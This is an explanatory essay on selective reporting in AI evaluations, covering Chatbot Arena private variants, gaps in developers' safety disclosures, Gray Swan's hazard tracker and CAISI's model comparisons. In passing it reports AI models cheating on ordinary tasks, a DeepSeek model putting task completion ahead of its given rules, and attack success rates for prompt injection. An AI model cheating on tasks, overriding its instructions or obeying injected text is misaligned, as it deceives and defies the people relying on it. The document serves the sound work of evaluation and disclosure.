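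Evaluators can withhold dangerous details without reporting selectively, as long as the decision doesn't depend on the results. Scale AI's DualChem benchmark has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale keeps the data private so that models can't learn the test, but the company still published its main findings. Models generally got about 50% of the questions right, and the best got about 67%. Keeping the questions secret doesn't favour any model. A developer would be reporting selectively if it published its biology score when the score was reassuring but withheld it on security grounds when it wasn't.

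### How much selection can add

Suppose ten versions of a model all have a true rating of 1400, and each measured rating has a standard error of 10 points. The largest of ten independent, normally distributed errors averages 1.54 standard errors, so the highest measured rating should be about 1415.

| Equal versions tested | Expected excess of the best rating |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
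| 5 | 12 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 20 | 19 points |
| 27 | 20 points |

A 15-point excess raises the expected share of wins against an equal rival only from 50% to 52%, but it is larger than P's 10-point lead over Q. The excess shrinks as votes accumulate, because four times as many votes halve the standard error. It disappears, on average, if the developer picks a version using one set of votes and publishes a rating based only on new ones.

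Picking benchmarks works the same way. Suppose a model is exactly as good as its rival on ten benchmarks, and the measured difference on each has a standard error of 3 points. If the developer publishes the three most favourable results, the model will appear to lead by 3.2 points on average.

Significance tests don't protect against selective reporting unless readers know how many tests the developer ran. A result is significant at 5% if a difference at least that large would arise by chance at most 5% of the time when there is no real difference. With 20 independent comparisons and no real differences, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A reader who sees all 20 results can discount a single significant one, because about one false alarm is expected, but a reader who sees only that result has no reason to discount it.

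The usual correction is to set a stricter significance threshold for each comparison. If the organisers make 20 comparisons and require significance at 0.25% (5% divided by 20), the chance of any false alarm falls to about 5%. But they must count every comparison they made, including those they did not publish.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of picking the best variant is on Chatbot Arena, where providers could test many variants at once and did not have to publish the scores of those they dropped. *The Leaderboard Illusion* draws on about 2 million votes and covers 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. For January to March 2025, it reports 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. Another 16 on Arena's separate vision leaderboard brought Meta's total to 43.

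Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and they disclose this. In an experiment that doesn't depend on anyone's motives, they submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model under different names. Arena rated one 1052 and the other 1069. The intervals around the two ratings were about 20 points either way, so a 17-point gap is unremarkable. Four other models ranked between the two copies, so a provider that could withdraw the lower score would have gained four places by luck.

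They then submitted two versions of a larger model, both strong candidates for release. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models ranked between them. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time, so Arena's voters probably did prefer one version.

The paper also simulates the gain from private testing, but its two estimates are hard to reconcile. The summary of findings gives a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants, while a later passage gives about 50 points for 20. If the measured scores follow a normal distribution, the first estimate requires a standard deviation of about 65 points between variants and the second about 27. The second looks more plausible, although the only evidence is the one pair of variants in the experiment, which differed by 38 points. Two random variants would differ by about 30 points on average with a standard deviation of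 27, and by about 73 with a standard deviation of 65.

If the second estimate is right and each rating has a standard error of 10 points, chance would account for only about 7 of the 50 points gained, and those 7 would disappear with new votes. The other 43 would come from finding a version that Arena's voters prefer.

When the paper came out, Arena rejected the charge of unfairness and replied that all providers were welcome to submit more models, so one that chose to test more was not taking anything from the others. Arena has a point, since finding out which version people prefer is a good reason to test. But a provider has to know that it can test privately, and the researchers say they learned of the practice only when they asked Arena why one of their own models was appearing so rarely. Making private testing available to everyone would also give every provider the chance to benefit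 from the excess due to luck, rather than remove it.

Through private testing, a provider can also learn what Arena's visitors ask. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, an automatic test built to imitate Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model gained little on other tasks. ArenaHard doesn't use human votes, so the gain on Arena itself could be smaller, but the experiment suggests that a provider can raise its rating without making a better model.

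The researchers want Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit each provider to, for example, three private variants at a time. Publishing every score matters more because it lets readers see how strongly each provider selected among its variants. For any leaderboard with private testing, readers should check how many versions each provider tried and whether the published rating includes the votes the provider used to choose that version.

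### When safety results are missing

Developers have a commercial reason to publish capability scores, but they publish safety scores less consistently. In May 2025, the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* described safety reports that were missing when models launched, arrived months later or never appeared. OpenAI had just opened a web page with regularly updated results on harmful content, jailbreaks, hallucinations and conflicting instructions.

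A table in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared seven developers that July. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, credited Anthropic with at least ten evaluations of biological and chemical risk for Claude Opus 4, with a high level of detail. The entry for DeepSeek's R1 was "None". Even a long list of evaluations can leave out a risk. The institute noted in its November update that Anthropic had not evaluated chemical risk at all, which a reader could easily miss in a column headed "Bio + Chem". Anthropic has since included chemical weapons in its card for Claude Opus 4.8.

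More developers now publish some safety information. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) found that more companies were testing for severe risks, but that the tests covered few risks and had weak validity, and that the outside reviews were "far from independent". The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reported that five large developers had published or updated fuller safety frameworks, though some of these still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions.

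Smaller developers often don't report risks. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues analysed nearly 460,000 model cards on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and extracted around 3,000 unique mentions of risk, or about one for every 150 cards. Many cards may repeat the same mention, so this isn't the share of cards that mention a risk, but it suggests that developers rarely describe the risks of their own models in any detail.

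When developers do publish results, readers often can't compare them. VentureBeat compared what four leading developers disclosed about prompt injection in spring 2026 and found that no two disclosures matched. Anthropic covered four kinds of agent in a 244-page document. Before safeguards engaged, an attacker took control of its newest model in a browser 31.5% of the time. OpenAI covered only connectors, which link a model to outside services. Google moved the subject into a separate safety framework, and Meta published no card for its closed model. Anthropic had the highest published figure of the four, perhaps only because it published the most.

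Economic theory suggests that developers should rarely withhold results. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each explained why sellers with good news have a reason to reveal it. Suppose developers' attack success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 40%, and readers assume that a silent developer is average, at 20%. Every developer below 20% then publishes. Those still silent now average 30%, so those between 20% and 30% have a reason to publish too, and so on until only the worst are silent.

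The argument fails if readers can't tell a hidden result from a test that nobody ran, or if developers' numbers come from different tests. The prompt-injection disclosures have both problems. A report can fix the first by listing the tests that weren't run, but fixing the second requires someone to run the same test on every model.

Outsiders can study a model most thoroughly when its developer releases its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Fangcun AI, a Chinese company, published an assessment of DeepSeek's version 4.1 that found large safety improvements, but also cases in which the model prioritised finishing a task over following the rules it had been given. According to Global Times, limited access to the inner workings of closed models can restrict such independent study.

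### Gray Swan's tracker

In December 2026 Gray Swan, the firm that tested Astra's resistance to attack, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety results. It has 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports. The firm says it runs its tests on each new release and publishes every result, but keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data.

Here are some of the early results, as reported by iAfrica:

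| Test (lower is better) | Lower rates | Higher rates |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating on ordinary tasks | GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8%, Claude Opus 5.5 4.1% | Grok 4.7 50.9%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8% |
| Prompt injection, within 15 attacks | Gemini 4 Argon 2.3%, Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5% | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% |

When one source publishes the results for all the models, it is much harder for a developer to choose which tests and rivals to report. Google could truthfully advertise Gemini 4 Argon's first place on prompt injection, but anyone can look up in the same source how often its Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats.

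Even with "every result" included, the tracker doesn't have a result for every model on every test. The benchmarks for chemical and biological misuse cover 54 models, and the one for cheating covers 20. The report on Google's Gemini 4 Neon has eight results. A result may be missing because the test doesn't suit the model or because a new test hasn't been run yet, but a blank looks the same whatever the reason. The tracker would be more useful if each blank came with an explanation.

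The headline figures also use different numbers of attempts. For chemical misuse, Gray Swan reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds, 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The prompt-injection figures allow 15 attacks. If attempts were independent, a 5.7% chance for one attempt would become about 59% for 15. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from Neon's 5.7% for chemical misuse and Argon's 2.3% for prompt injection that Google's defences against chemical misuse are about half as good as those against prompt injection.

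Gray Swan has business ties with some of the companies it ranks. It tested Astra before release and developed 12 new safety benchmarks with Nvidia. It says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. Nvidia's Nemotron has the worst prompt-injection result, which is some evidence that the partnership didn't make Gray Swan lenient. But readers have to take Gray Swan's word that it publishes everything, because outsiders can't check private tests for missing results. An independent auditor could do so if given access to the logs.

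The tracker covers only safety, so a buyer who used it to choose a model would learn nothing about how well the model does the work or whether people like its answers.

### CAISI's comparisons

In 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government office within NIST, came closer to a joint report when it compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*, CAISI found that the DeepSeek models lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption, with the largest performance gaps in software engineering and cybersecurity. A firm considering a cheap model could see the model's capability and security results in the same report.

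The weakness is in the choice of comparisons. The American models included OpenAI's GPT-5 series and Anthropic's Opus 4, but four models can't represent a country's developers. Later data from Gray Swan's tests show how much the selection can matter. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models take the top seven places for not cheating. Among other American models, xAI's Grok 4.7 cheats in about half of its runs, and nearly every set of prompt injections succeeds against Nvidia's Nemotron. A comparison that used models like these two to represent the United States could have reached a different conclusion about security.

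CAISI's results for the seven models may well be correct, but they leave doubt about the general claim that American models are more secure than Chinese ones. To support that claim, the evaluators would need to sample models from each country by a rule set beforehand and separate the effect of nationality from that of openness. People can download DeepSeek's models and run them without the developer's filters, which isn't possible with a closed model such as Opus 4.

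The office's instructions favour one kind of comparison. The office has since been renamed, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its duties. It assesses the capabilities of both American and adversary systems, but it is told to look for backdoors and "malign foreign influence" only in adversaries' systems. It is also supposed to ensure American dominance of international standards. The office could still measure every model fairly, but readers have good reason to ask what it found when it ran the same security tests on American models.

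CAISI published less as 2026 went on. According to NIST, it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. In June, administration officials told it to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. It kept testing models internally, but NIST's site lists a later assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. In November, the news aggregator Head Topics reported in *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void* that the office had again stopped publishing and had no permanent leader.

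A halt that covers every model isn't selective reporting, because it doesn't depend on the results. If officials later allow some assessments and block others without giving a rule, readers won't know whether they are seeing a fair sample. Readers can already ask this about the assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, since both models are Chinese.

### The contents of a joint report

The failures described here suggest what a report on all three tracks should contain:

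1. The plan, with the date on which the organisers fixed it. It names the tests, systems, configurations, numbers of attempts, weights and gates. The organisers can change it later if they list the changes and the reasons.
2. Every test they ran on the system, and the number of earlier versions they or the developer tried.
3. The configuration behind each number.
4. An interval for each number, showing how far chance could have moved it.
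5. The separate results, before any composite.
6. The composite, if there is one, with its formula, its scales and the weights at which first place changes.
7. The conflicts between tracks, such as a model that voters like because it refuses less.
8. What is missing, and why.

Suppose P's developer tried ten versions in the voting and entered the best, while the other two developers entered one each. The main table for the invented models could then look like this:

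| | P | Q | R | Configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 500 tasks | 90% ± 3 | 80% ± 4 | 70% ± 4 | Full product, normal token budget |
| Attack success, 500 attempts | 20% ± 4 | 8% ± 2 | 2% ± 1 | Full product, filters on |
| Rating from votes | 1460 ± 20 | 1450 ± 20 | 1380 ± 20 | Full product, harmless prompts only |
| Versions tried in the voting | 10 | 1 | 1 | |
| Over-refusal | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | No money left after the attack tests |

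The row on versions gives a reason to doubt P's lead in the votes. If the ten versions were equally good, selection would have added about 15 points to P's rating, and the best estimate of its true rating would be 1445, below Q's. The last row suggests that R may resist attacks by refusing often, which no composite of the other rows would show.

With fixed endpoints and equal weights, Q's composite score is only 0.002 higher than P's. Chance error in the difference is about 0.012, six times the difference, so the report should call this a tie. It should also give the safety weights at which first place changes, which are 0.32 and 0.63 on this scale.

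Raza and colleagues propose a similar order. They report a profile of eight dimensions, each on a scale from 0 to 4 with an interval, and allow a weighted total only for a specific decision. The evaluator must declare the weights before scoring and justify them for that use. The framework has overrides for serious failures. For example, if an agent takes unsafe actions in at least 20% of cases, its safety score is 0 whatever its other safety results. This override would not apply to an agent at 19%, so the report should include the measured rate along with the score.

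Their framework gives "N/A" instead of zero to a dimension that nobody could measure for a given type of system. This is fair to the system, but if someone later averages the remaining scores, a developer that knows its results has an incentive to withhold the lowest. P's mean is 0.762 with all three tracks. It would fall to 0.743 if its developer withheld the attack results, but rise to 0.850 if the developer withheld the votes instead.

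Organisers can avoid this by giving a range. Without attack results, P's mean could be anything from 0.495, if every attack succeeded, to 0.829, if none did. R's 0.717 lies inside that range, so the report can't rank P above R until someone tests P. Giving a range encourages developers with good safety results to publish them, and nobody has to guess why the others haven't published theirs.

STREAM, a standard that researchers proposed in 2025 for reporting chemical and biological tests in developers' model reports, partly overlaps with the eight items. Developers who follow it explain which threat a test relates to, how they built and scored it, how they brought out the model's full ability, how people perform on the same test, and what they concluded from the result. This is more detail about a single test than the eight items require, and a joint report would benefit from including it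 for its dangerous-capability tests. But STREAM isn't meant for weighing one track against another, so it doesn't cover votes or weights.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra is good at showing how settings and scoring rules change a result, as with the confirmation policy and the refused laboratory questions. It is weaker on the first two of the eight items, because OpenAI chose the tests for its own product. Readers can't tell from the card alone whether OpenAI ran other tests and left them out. Filing a test plan with an outside body before testing would settle that without making the card longer.

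### Cost, trade secrets and dangerous details

A report like this is expensive if it requires more testing, and evaluators differ widely in funding and staff. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (2026) reports that the UK institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. A university team would have much less than either.

But most of the expense is in running the tests. Adding a result to an appendix, along with the date, the harness and the number of attempts, costs almost nothing. A small budget therefore justifies planning fewer tests, but not leaving out results. Raza and colleagues also let the depth of an evaluation depend on how capable and risky the system is, so a harmless spelling checker doesn't need long adversarial testing.

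Commercial secrecy is a better objection. A developer that had to publish a score for every experimental version would reveal to its competitors how many models it was training and how good they were. It might respond by testing less, which would be worse for everyone. *The Leaderboard Illusion* accepts that there are good reasons for private testing but still recommends publishing all the scores. A milder rule would protect most of the secret by having the developer publish only the number of versions and the spread of their scores, without naming or describing any of them. The organisers would then base the final rating on new votes. Readers could judge how much selection took place, and competitors would learn little about any one model.

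Developers may also fear that openness will make them look bad, as Anthropic's 31.5% did next to three companies with no comparable figure. Better reporting by one company can't fix that, so an outside party needs to run the same test on all of the companies, and journalists need to treat a missing number as a finding.

Some details are too dangerous to publish. A report can withhold the questions in a biology test, the attacks that worked and the answers they produced, and still give the number of questions, the score and its uncertainty interval. The decision is harder when the score itself could help an attacker. For example, an attacker could use a public ranking of how easily 54 models give help with biological weapons to choose which model to try.

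That risk is real but probably small for a model that anyone can use, since an attacker can try several in an afternoon. Publishing also lets buyers and regulators learn about the weakness and puts pressure on the developer to fix it. For a closed model, the testers can give the developer a few weeks to repair the weakness before they publish. That works less well for a model people have already downloaded, because nobody can repair every copy. In that case the testers may reasonably publish only that the model failed and leave out which kind of attack worked.

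Someone without a stake in the result should see whatever the organisers withhold. An outside reviewer with the right clearance can compare the full results with the published ones and check that the organisers withheld the same kinds of detail for every model, including those that did well.
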